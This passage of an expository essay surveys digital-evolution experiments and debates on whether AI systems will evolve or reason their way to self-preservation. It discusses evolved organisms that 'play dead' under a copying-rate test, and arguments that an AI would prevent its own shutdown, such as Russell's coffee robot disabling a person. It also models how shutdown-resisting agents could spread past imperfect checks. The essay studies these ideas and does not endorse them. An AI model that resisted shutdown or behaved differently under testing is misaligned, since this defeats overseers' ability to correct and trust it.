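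Other runs ended very differently. In one, 2,859 addresses held a comparison instruction. Another ended with almost no activity and 1,323 copies of the addition instruction. In a jungle that started without MICE, 212 of the 220 possible processes eventually got stuck on single lines that pointed to themselves. These loops closely resemble Perry's hiders and the passive warriors in Andersen's closed populations. An endless one-line loop seems to be the easiest way for a process to last in this kind of memory, and it can arise whether or not anyone rewards survival.

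Coreworld is therefore a partial answer to the critic's objection. No programmer wrote the MOV-SPL mixture and no experimenter preferred it, yet it persisted where hand-written replicators failed. It spread by overwriting its surroundings, so it did more than outlast them as a hard rock outlasts a soft one.

It is weaker evidence of natural selection in Lewontin's sense, which requires parents to pass their differences on to their offspring. The mixture expanded and merged with whatever it met, keeping the same two ingredients but not their order, instead of making true copies of itself. This makes it hard to say where one individual ended and another began. The researchers also admit that they partly designed the first stage by starting with MICE.

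The mixture did not acquire better defences either. Rasmussen and colleagues found that the system stopped developing after three major changes. Once it settled into a stable combination, too few of the ten instructions could become part of it without disrupting it, so more varied structures could not build up.

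## Digital worlds where selection acts on copying programs

The organisms in Ray's Tierra have clear boundaries, copy their own code and pass on their copying errors, so they come much closer to meeting Lewontin's three conditions than the mixture of instructions that took over Coreworld. Ray set no fitness function. An organism leaves descendants if it gets enough memory and processor time to finish copying itself before the reaper removes it.

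Ray kept the organisms inside a simulated computer partly because he worried that evolving machine code could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve much. Core War's language has only about ten basic instructions, but most of them include numbers such as memory addresses, so Ray estimated that an error could turn one instruction into any of about 100 billion.

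Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Five bits encode exactly 32 possibilities, so an error that flips one bit always produces another valid instruction. Ray also had programs find their own parts by pattern instead of by address. A jump includes a short pattern, and the processor goes to the nearest complementary pattern in memory, so the jump still works if the code has moved.

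Copying introduced about one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so roughly one in every 13 to 31 copies of the 80-instruction ancestor contained a new error. Errors also occurred at random in the rest of memory, so an organism would eventually break down even if the reaper never reached it. When memory was about 80 percent full, the reaper began removing organisms from the front of a queue that newborns joined at the back. An organism moved forward in the queue when it made errors and back when it succeeded with either of two difficult instructions.

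### Parasites and resistance in Tierra

Tierra's ancestor measured its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end. A third marker, in the middle, showed where the copying routine began, and a single flipped bit could turn it into a second end marker. An organism with this mutation calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions into its offspring, leaving out the copying routine.

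The short offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let organisms run one another's code, though not overwrite it. When a short organism searched for a copying routine, it could find a neighbour's and use it to copy itself. Ray calls such organisms parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and other kinds of organism followed.

| Organism | Instructions | How it reproduces |
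|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, and 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can live alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself, and captures the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
| Social organism | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar organisms, which complete its jumps |
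| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social organisms and captures processors that pass from one to the other |

Ray tested the hosts' resistance by putting them together with parasites. The 45-instruction parasite and the ancestor settled into a stable cycle in which both survived, but with a resistant host, the parasite reproduced a little and soon disappeared. Resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing.

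A 51-instruction parasite eventually overcame the resistance. It descended directly from the 45-instruction kind, with seven new instructions replacing one old one. Ray tried 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the same host, and none could invade. The resistance was therefore narrow, like the RNA molecule's resistance to a single chemical.

The hyperparasite differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions, but Ray attributes its success to two changes. First, when a parasite's processor ran the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine continued into the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. Second, the hyperparasite measured itself again after every copy, which loaded its own location and length into whatever processor was running the code. From then on, the parasite's processor made hyperparasites, and the hyperparasites drove the parasites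 to extinction.

These are good examples of selected persistence. Variants arose when programs were copied with errors or mixed their code, and Ray's competition experiments show that the new features affected which lineages lasted. There is weaker evidence that selection built each feature over many rounds. Some of the hyperparasite's 19 differences may have had no effect, and changing a single bit was enough to produce the first parasite.

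At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a descendant that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. This saved time because the organism had to check whether it had finished only once for every three instructions. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling. Ray points out that the algorithm works only if every part is in place, and wonders how random errors could have produced it. A version that copied two instructions on each pass would already have saved some time, so the intermediate steps may have been useful, but Ray didn't trace them.

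Ray still designed much of Tierra. He wrote the ancestor, the language, the rules of death and the protection that stopped organisms from overwriting one another. He also decided how to divide processor time among organisms. When every organism got an equal share, short ones had an advantage, and the smallest self-copier shrank to 22 instructions. It needed 146 steps to reproduce, compared with the ancestor's 839. When Ray gave longer organisms extra time, one run produced organisms of more than 23,000 instructions.

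Ray's rules therefore largely determined whether organisms grew or shrank, but they did not specify parasites or resistance, which arose because each organism was part of the others' environment. The ancestor had no defence against parasites, which did not exist until some of its descendants evolved into them.

### Slow programs that outlast fast ones

Avida, the later system that Sperl also borrowed from, usually gives each organism its own place on a grid. An organism's copy instruction occasionally makes errors. The organism's offspring takes over a neighbouring place, killing any organism already there. Experimenters can also give extra processor time to organisms that perform simple logical tasks.

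In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida to ask whether the fastest copier always wins. They compared 40 pairs of populations. Both populations in a pair came from the same ancestor and evolved in the same environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population ended up copying itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

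The researchers then made the two programs in each of those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough. It had evolved where errors were common, and more of its mutated offspring still worked well. A Caltech announcement describes a group of fast programs as sitting on a "high and narrow peak", where a small step in any direction leads a long way down. The researchers called the result "survival of the flattest" because the slower programs occupied a lower, flatter peak.

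The mutation rate at which the winner changes depends on both speed and robustness. Suppose the fast program makes *r* times as many copies as the slow one, and a share *f* of mutations ruins the fast program, while a smaller share *s* ruins the slow one. The slow program wins when copies average more than ln *r* / (*f* − *s*) mutations. With *r* at 1.5, *f* at 0.7 and *s* at 0.4, this threshold is about 1.35 mutations per copy.

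Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the 12 competitions. They confirmed the effect under the original conditions, with 3,600 organisms in each competition. But the mutation rate at which the slower program began to win depended partly on the order of priority in which organisms first got processor time, which was an arbitrary setting.

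Wilke and colleagues used one fixed order for all competitions within a pair. When Comas and colleagues used a new random order each time, the average threshold rose from about 1.4 mutations per copy to about 2.0, but one pair's threshold fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern. Because RNA viruses usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer, Comas and colleagues doubted that the thresholds could apply to them. Other researchers have since extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria, as Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) note in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

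Survival of the flattest is selected persistence in a lineage. The winning program lasts because its offspring tend to work even when they differ from their parent, like the sturdy warriors that spread in Core War breeding programs. It doesn't detect or repair errors, or keep any particular copy running longer. Nobody rewarded its robustness to mutation, and at low mutation rates the benefit didn't make up for the loss of speed.

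### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Wilke's co-authors, got a stranger result while studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Joel Lehman and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately from speed, so he tried to prevent organisms from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

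Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always gave organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test didn't detect that they copied faster elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues describe them as "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still went up. Organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that earned them extra processor time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. A mutant faced the test only once, when the mutation occurred, so one that passed by luck could benefit from the task afterwards, as could its offspring without new mutations. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any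 organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The organisms could evolve to slow down only during the test without knowing about it or wanting to mislead the tester, though the same behavior in a person would suggest both. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop copying whenever it receives the test inputs. Its measured rate is zero, which is no faster than its parent's, so it passes. If those inputs are rare in the main environment, it loses little copying time there. If a later mutation makes one of its descendants copy faster, the test still measures a rate of zero, and that descendant passes too.

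That is only one possible route, because Lehman and colleagues don't give the organisms' code. But it shows that a response to particular inputs is enough, even if the organism contains no information about what the test measures or what happens to those that fail. Ofria's change of inputs also counts against the idea that the organisms had a general understanding of the test. Organisms that did might have adjusted their behaviour when the inputs changed, but here a different response had to evolve.

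One can still call the behaviour deceptive in a limited sense. According to selected-effects theories of function, stopping was *for* passing the test, because earlier organisms that stopped had escaped deletion and left descendants. A moth's colouring is for hiding from birds in the same sense, even if the moth knows nothing about birds. Stopping was also a response to one threat in one situation, so it is poor evidence of a self-preservation drive.

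### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida start with a human-written ancestor, so a critic could say that selection only modified a tendency to copy that was there by design. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones.

A simulated "soup" started with 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. The programming language had ten instructions, and most byte values did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the system paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it into two programs again. Code and data shared the same space, so a run could change either program. There was no fitness function, and the number of programs stayed constant.

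A program in this soup can multiply only by overwriting others. Copying itself over its partner leaves two copies, and 17 doublings would be enough to fill the soup. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the whole soup compressed, since many similar programs compress much better than random ones.

Replicators took over in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They took over in only three of another 1,000 runs of 128 epochs each, so takeovers were seldom due to a successful replicator among the initial programs. Random mutations weren't necessary either, since replicators took over in about half the runs when the researchers turned mutation off and used a fixed pattern of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

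The ability to copy did not guarantee survival. A working, hand-written replicator placed in a random soup took over within 128 epochs only 22 percent of the time. The first program in a pair runs first, so if the replicator is second, the other program's code may destroy it.

Results varied greatly with the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also emerged in simulations of the Z80, a real processor. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but none appeared there either. Handwritten replicators often took over in both versions, so both could support copying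 once it had started. The researchers suspect that the shortest possible replicator was too long to arise by chance.

Another Forth experiment produced something like a defence. All the code lay in one continuous block of 65,536 bytes, and the processor started at random points. Replicators that could take over usually emerged within about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. They tended to have a long stretch of code that did nothing, followed by a short copying section.

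Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the idle stretch helped because starting in the middle of the copying section usually caused an error. With more idle code in front, a program started at a random point was more likely to run the copying section from its beginning. In Coreworld, stray processes that started in the middle of MICE helped to destroy it. The Forth replicators had some protection against a similar accident, but they made fewer copies as a result. Nobody wrote this protection or scored programs for having it. The explanation is the researchers' best guess, and they don't report removing the idle code to test it.

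#### A simpler explanation for the first replicator

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2024 study, questioned the earlier account of how replicators arise. They developed a test that recognises an individual replicator by running it repeatedly with different random partners, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over the soup. They then compared the soup with a search that generated random programs one after another.

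| How the programs arose | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, with all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with one more useful byte value made common | 94,000 |

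Interaction was about six times as efficient as a random search that drew all byte values equally often, but the other random searches were far more efficient than interaction. Knierim and colleagues got similar results when they changed a few bytes at a time instead of generating whole programs. With 1 byte in 200 changing at each step, the search using the best mix of bytes found a replicator after an average of 1.9 million programs, compared with 950 million when all byte values were equally likely.

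The random search in this comparison had some human help. The researchers knew which bytes were instructions, and they chose the extra byte value in the last row because it helps a program line up its copy with its partner. Even so, the results show that a random search with a sensible mix of bytes can find a first replicator without programs building on one another's code.

Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread. In another experiment, the researchers cancelled interactions that joined pieces of code in too many successive steps or from too many sources. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under strict limits, but they couldn't take over. Chance can therefore produce the first replicator. Natural selection can't explain its origin because it had no replicating ancestors, but it can explain which replicators persist once they copy themselves and compete.

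#### When programs also had to solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* by Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), random programs could improve their chances by doing arithmetic. The researchers divided 524,288 Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long, among 32 separate grids. Each grid had its own polynomial for programs to calculate, such as one involving the square or cube of a number. The runs lasted a million epochs.

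Before a program could interact with another, the system tested it on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance of being allowed to interact. One that passed had a much higher chance, up to 100 percent, though the researchers reduced that chance if the program took many steps. To be copied, a program that passed still had to overwrite a partner with its own code.

Replication and correct calculation reliably emerged together, but replicators initially made the population worse at arithmetic. The first kind to spread needed all 32 bytes to copy itself, which left no room for calculation. The number of solved tasks fell as these replicators took over, because a program that calculates correctly but doesn't copy itself is eventually overwritten by one that does.

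A more compact kind of replicator later replaced the first. It used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes to reproduce. More of its copies also survived mutation. It still took over, though more slowly, when the researchers removed the advantage for solving tasks. When they kept that advantage, the spare bytes could hold code for calculation, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew.

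The researchers then removed the block-copying instruction and two similar ones. When solving tasks brought an advantage, a replicator with its own copying loop took over instead. Without that advantage, it hadn't finished replacing the early replicators after ten million epochs. This suggests that selection can preserve a lineage's ability to copy itself while completely changing how it copies.

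Some programs also behaved differently when the system tested them, as Ofria's organisms had. During the test, one storage location in the processor held the input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16, but during interactions it always held zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early when the value wasn't zero, and some lineages used the value to skip their copying code during the test. This became more common as the researchers increased the penalty for taking many steps.

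These programs saved steps by leaving out work that brought no benefit during the test. They weren't hiding their ability to copy, because the test didn't penalise copying itself. Programs can therefore evolve to copy in one situation but not in another either because the test deletes good copiers or because copying wastes time there.

Cicala and colleagues still supplied the processor, the mutations, the tasks and the rule that gave successful programs more chances to interact, but they didn't supply a replicator. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence than Tierra that copying can begin and improve without anyone programming it. It doesn't show that self-copying is the best way to get useful programs, because programs solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers built copying into the system instead.

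### Lineages that last because their members die

Selection in these worlds favours programs that leave more descendants, and a program's death may increase the number its lineage leaves. Suppose a program would make one more copy if it stayed alive, but its death would free enough resources for five relatives to make an average of 0.3 extra copies each. Its death would then lose the lineage one copy and gain it 1.5. A heritable tendency to die in those circumstances can spread if the relatives share it.

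Biologists have usually held that selection can't directly favour a shorter life, and that ageing evolves because harmful effects late in life either matter little to reproduction or come with benefits earlier on. In *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015) argue that this view depends on averaging over the whole population, which leaves out how organisms affect their own surroundings.

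The simulated "consumers" lived on a grid of renewable resources, as animals live on plants. They were simple entries in the grid, not programs that ran their own copying code. A consumer could reproduce into a neighbouring place that had resources, and sometimes used up the resources in its own place. Each inherited a reproduction rate and a built-in chance of dying at each step, and both could mutate. Dying did not benefit the individual.

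Limited lifespans evolved at every combination of resource growth and consumption that the researchers tried in the basic model. In three examples, the average built-in lifespan settled at 2.7, 7.6 and 170 steps. Longer-lived mutants did better at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations, but they used up the resources around them. Their descendants inherited poor surroundings, and shorter-lived consumers from richer areas replaced them.

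Werfel and colleagues also tested whether a single newcomer could take over an established population. In one setting, a newcomer whose descendants could evolve built-in death took over a population of immortals in about 2.5 percent of trials, compared with about 0.002 percent for an immortal newcomer. In several million trials across different settings, no immortal took over a population with built-in death.

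The result held up when the researchers let consumers move around, reproduce sexually or age gradually. However, consumers had to affect mainly their own part of the grid and be able to exhaust the resources there. Limited lifespans did not evolve when offspring could spread across most of the grid, which in effect made the population well mixed, or when resources were so plentiful that consumers could hardly run short.

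A worm that can reach any vulnerable machine on the internet may be closer to the well-mixed case, so this model gives little reason to expect such worms to evolve limited lifespans. When Werfel and colleagues added deaths from outside causes, consumers evolved a lower built-in death rate, and the total death rate stayed about the same. Built-in death might therefore be less of an advantage to organisms in a system with an active reaper.

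#### Self-sacrifice in Avida

Avida provides a more direct test because its organisms run their own copying code. *Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) added an instruction that had a 5 percent chance of killing the organism each time the instruction ran. The ancestor didn't use the instruction, but mutations could introduce it. Organisms otherwise died only when a neighbour's offspring took their place.

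In one version, a successful death made the future offspring of relatives within two spaces run five times as fast. In another, it made the offspring of nearby non-relatives run at a fifth of the normal speed. By default, organisms counted as relatives if their 100-instruction programs differed in no more than three places. The researchers ran 30 populations under each set of conditions for about 2,000 generations.

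| Effect of a successful death | Share of organisms that attempted it |
|---|---|
| Nearby relatives benefit | 12.52% |
| Nearby non-relatives suffer | 7.11% |
| No effect on others | 0.09% |

The last row shows that selection did act against deaths that didn't help relatives. Mutations kept introducing the death instruction, but it stayed rare. It became much more common only when death gave relatives an advantage, so that advantage must explain the difference. Vostinar and colleagues conclude that selection through relatives is enough for self-sacrifice to evolve, even if the organism that dies gains nothing.

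The experimenters wrote the death instruction, chose its large effects and gave it a perfect way to recognise relatives. The organisms only had to evolve to use it. The experiment therefore shows that selection can favour self-sacrifice once a suitable means exists, but not how likely such a means is to arise.

The results also depended on how relatives were defined. Organisms without the death instruction can benefit from others' deaths if the definition is too broad. If it is too narrow, even a mutant that carries the instruction may not count as a relative, and a lineage with useful new mutations may have trouble spreading. Helping relatives worked over a narrower range of definitions than harming competitors did. Under some conditions, some populations never evolved self-sacrifice that helped relatives, but every population evolved at least some self-sacrifice when the deaths harmed competitors.

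## Arguments over whether AI systems will evolve a drive to survive

Boudry and Friederich trace the idea that machines will evolve to dominate humans back to *Darwin Among the Machines*, an article that the novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Much of the current debate is about whether AI systems will come to protect their own existence, and whether they could do so without evolving.

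### No evolution, no drive

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, that people greatly overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover. Their argument has three premises:

1. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it.
2. AI systems did not come about through natural selection.
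3. Intelligence supplies the means of reaching goals, but no goals of its own.

They conclude that AI systems had no need to develop a survival instinct, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

The premises support the claim that an AI system can lack a survival instinct, but they don't show that it will lack one unless natural selection is the only possible source of such an instinct. Dennett's robot is a counterexample to that condition, because it protects itself as a sleeper built it to do. The article's evidence from animals also concerns dominance more than survival. Female orangutans are intelligent and don't seek dominance, but they still avoid danger.

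*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the second premise. It accepts that AI undergoes selection but argues that AI is selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive and eager to please. Whether this argument is reassuring depends on what people select for.

### Staying on to fetch the coffee

An older argument implies that AI systems could protect themselves without any evolutionary history. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems will have "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He included self-preservation among these drives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the reason as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that a system can't pursue its goal after it has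 been shut down.

The general idea, that very different goals give a system reasons to pursue the same subgoals, is known as instrumental convergence. For self-preservation, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system chooses actions by how much they help it achieve some goal.
2. For almost any goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
3. It can recognise this and has some way to prevent a shutdown.
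4. So it will tend to prevent a shutdown, unless something counteracts the tendency.

Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives Omohundro's reason for the first premise. A chess program that must also play checkers needs a way to weigh one game against the other. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro cites a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximises the expected value of such a function.

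Russell reduced the argument to a toy problem in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange that followed the *Scientific American* article. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution is to press the button, however small the chance of interruption.

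Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 10 percent chance the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. If its designers subtract a penalty of more than 0.1 for pressing, leaving the person alone is the better choice. LeCun replied that designers would include safeguards of this kind and could add more when they discovered unexpected behaviour. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

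Russell's result holds for the problem he described, but LeCun's points show how much it depends on the details. A robot with an open-ended task never reaches the point where it can safely stop, and a penalty works only if it covers every way of avoiding shutdown that the robot can find. In the later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complained that nobody in the exchange had framed the question properly, and that they should have asked how likely it is, given the environment and the goals a system might have, that seeking power is the best policy or that a system will learn to seek it.

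#### A third source of persistence

Instrumental self-preservation is a third source of persistence, alongside design and selection. Russell's robot prevents its own shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Nobody programmed this defence, and the robot has no ancestors that survived because they had one. Like a designed defence, it can counter a threat that has never occurred, but the robot plans the defence itself, and its programmer may not have thought of the threat.

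An instrumental defence should also last only while it serves the goal. The stealth virus returns a false answer to a scanner in all circumstances, whereas the robot should stop resisting shutdown once the coffee arrives. It might even switch itself off if that helped achieve its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself so that the stronger could take control.

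In a discussion at Human Progress, one commenter challenges the whole argument with the example of a drone whose only instruction is to find its target and blow itself up. Such a drone seems to have no use for self-preservation, but if it can plan, it would need to avoid being shot down on the way. The example shows that instrumental self-preservation can be temporary, which is compatible with Russell's argument.

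An AI system's ability to create subgoals does not show that it would want to survive as people do. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, discussing a test of a chatbot, concluded that "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine asked him about this for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he appealed to the ability of intelligent agents to create subgoals. But a subgoal gives a system a reason to survive only while survival serves its main goal, whereas most people want to live even when none of their projects requires it.

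#### Whether a program's goal is really a goal

In *What Does AI Want*, Boudry makes the philosophical objection that "goal" means two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are drives that persist across contexts and belong to a being with a sense of self, while a program's "goal" is a narrow target tied to a task. An unprompted language model does nothing. Boudry also cites Eric Drexler's point that many AI systems are loose collections of models that start up for a brief task, so there may be no lasting agent to preserve.

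This objection works well for chess programs, because they search only through moves on a board, and none of those moves can stop someone from closing the program. But Russell's robot doesn't need a sense of self to avoid shutdown. It only has to predict its own shutdown and have an action that prevents it.

Boudry and Friederich themselves expected companies to have strong incentives to build systems with "situational awareness", because such systems would be more capable. This awareness covers what a system is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. The objection therefore shows that having a target isn't enough to give a program a reason to protect itself. How many AI systems will meet the other conditions is an empirical question.

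In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry takes evolution more seriously than instrumental convergence as a possible source of survival drives. He calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and says that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will be subject to natural selection even though people build them. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

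He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require selfish intentions. An AI that takes over a person's job often behaves selfishly under this definition.

Hendrycks supports the second premise by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions. He says there will be many agents with different abilities and goals, because companies, armies and individuals want different things. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, imitate successful ones and reuse their training data. Some will spread more than others, as successful products do.

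Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, a general mathematical description of how traits change in a population, doesn't even require reproduction. In the simplest case, where each new agent has the same trait as its predecessor, the equation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves, and a bar means an average. The trait becomes more common if agents that have it leave more successors than agents without it. Suppose half of all agents resist shutdown. If they average 1.2 successors and the others average 1, their share rises to about 55 percent. If customers dislike agents that resist shutdown, and those agents average only 0.8 successors, their share falls to about 44 percent.

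The equation therefore applies equally well to selection for docility. Meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't establish that selfish agents will outcompete the others, so Hendrycks also needs evidence about which agents will leave more successors.

His biological examples include lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Nobody decides which lions and cuckoos reproduce. His software example, the history of web browsers, supports the opposite conclusion. Chrome spread because people liked features such as tabs and pop-up blocking. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but users switched to other browsers, and Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022.

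Hendrycks has a better argument about side constraints, the limits companies place on how an agent may pursue its goal. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". If the second agent makes more money, other companies may copy it. Companies may also remove human oversight after months without an obvious problem. Each company chooses what to copy, but their combined choices could produce a population of agents that nobody wanted.

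Hendrycks expects AI agents to develop self-preservation because they must keep functioning to achieve their goals, which is also Omohundro's argument. Competition could then spread self-preservation too, but in this scenario it doesn't explain the trait's origin, because it would select among agents that already protect themselves for instrumental reasons.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they say Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection". He first defines it broadly, to include breeding by humans, but his conclusion that selection produces selfishness relies on a narrower definition, in which nobody guides the selection. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs through selection that also meets Lewontin's conditions.

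AI researchers still commonly use the term "natural selection" broadly. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a way to improve the software around an AI model by keeping the better variants, and states that it means the term literally. But the method uses a measured score to choose which variants to keep, so the label alone indicates very little about what will evolve.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models AI systems that design their successors, also predicts that people will at first decide which lineages get computing resources.

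*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as the most prominent selection pressure on the strongest current systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance on a chosen objective. It usually changes one model instead of selecting among competing models, so it differs from the selection in Lewontin's summary even when both favour the same behaviour.

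Biologists disagree about whether human control of reproduction is the right test of domestication. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* traces this test to the second half of the nineteenth century. But Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose through a wider range of interactions with people. Most house cats, for example, choose their own mates. For AI, it is more useful to ask directly who decides which systems to copy and what they reward.

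Human control doesn't guarantee docility either. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs and point out that an army could select AI systems for lethality. People may also select for a trait without meaning to. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders simply kept the animals they liked best. A company that keeps whichever agent completes the most work might similarly favour agents that avoid interruptions.

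Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out which traits people are selecting for and pretends to have them. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the story can't explain how selfishness evolved. This is a good reply to the case of a deliberate schemer, but similar behavior can evolve without a prior motive to hide, as it did in the Avida organisms that stopped copying during Ofria's test.

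Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's warning in one situation, which they call "going feral". If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, natural selection could favour those that were hardest to remove. Even then, the process might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan changes to their successors.

### Breeders and ecosystems: the exchange in PNAS

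In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They think AI could become dangerous once it can evolve towards greater complexity, possibly long before it matches human intelligence.

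Unlike Boudry and Friederich, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also treats breeding as a concern. According to a figure caption it reproduces, farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over an animal's reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken control.

Boudry responded in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and at greater length in a blog post, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*. In the post, he points to chess computers, which developers have improved for decades without making them any harder to control. He says a desire to escape or dominate must either be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection.

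Neither the comparison with animal breeding nor the one with chess programs settles the matter. Breeders selected for traits that affect how easily animals can be controlled, including meekness in dogs. Chess skill gives a program no means of resisting its operators, but an agent that can write code and use other computers has abilities that could help it resist. Boudry is right that ability doesn't supply a motive, but the two possible sources of motive he names leave out instrumental reasoning.

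The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think the spread of these models is more like ecology than husbandry, because many people and companies influence which variants spread, and some will favour models that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry compares these people and companies to the many farmers who shaped medieval crops, who wanted different things and so were unlikely to push every crop in the same direction.

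Boudry's comparison is a reason to expect variety, but the selectors might still share a preference without realising it. If users with different aims all keep agents that rarely stop working, a tendency to keep running could spread.

#### The limits of judging systems by behaviour

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied to Boudry's letter in July 2026. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do, because people can't fully understand the systems' inner workings. Such tests can miss failures that are rare but catastrophic.

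A simple calculation shows how this could undermine breeding. Suppose agents that resist shutdown get more work done and are therefore copied 20 percent more often than others, but developers find and discard 10 percent of them in each round. Resisters would then leave 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 copies for every one that other agents leave, and would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 60 rounds. If the developers caught more than one in six, resisters would become rarer.

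*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a more elaborate model. People in the model can restore failed AI systems or give extra resources to those whose behaviour they favour. If they direct these rewards too inaccurately, selection favours AI systems with no alignment with human interests, even when the systems can't restore themselves.

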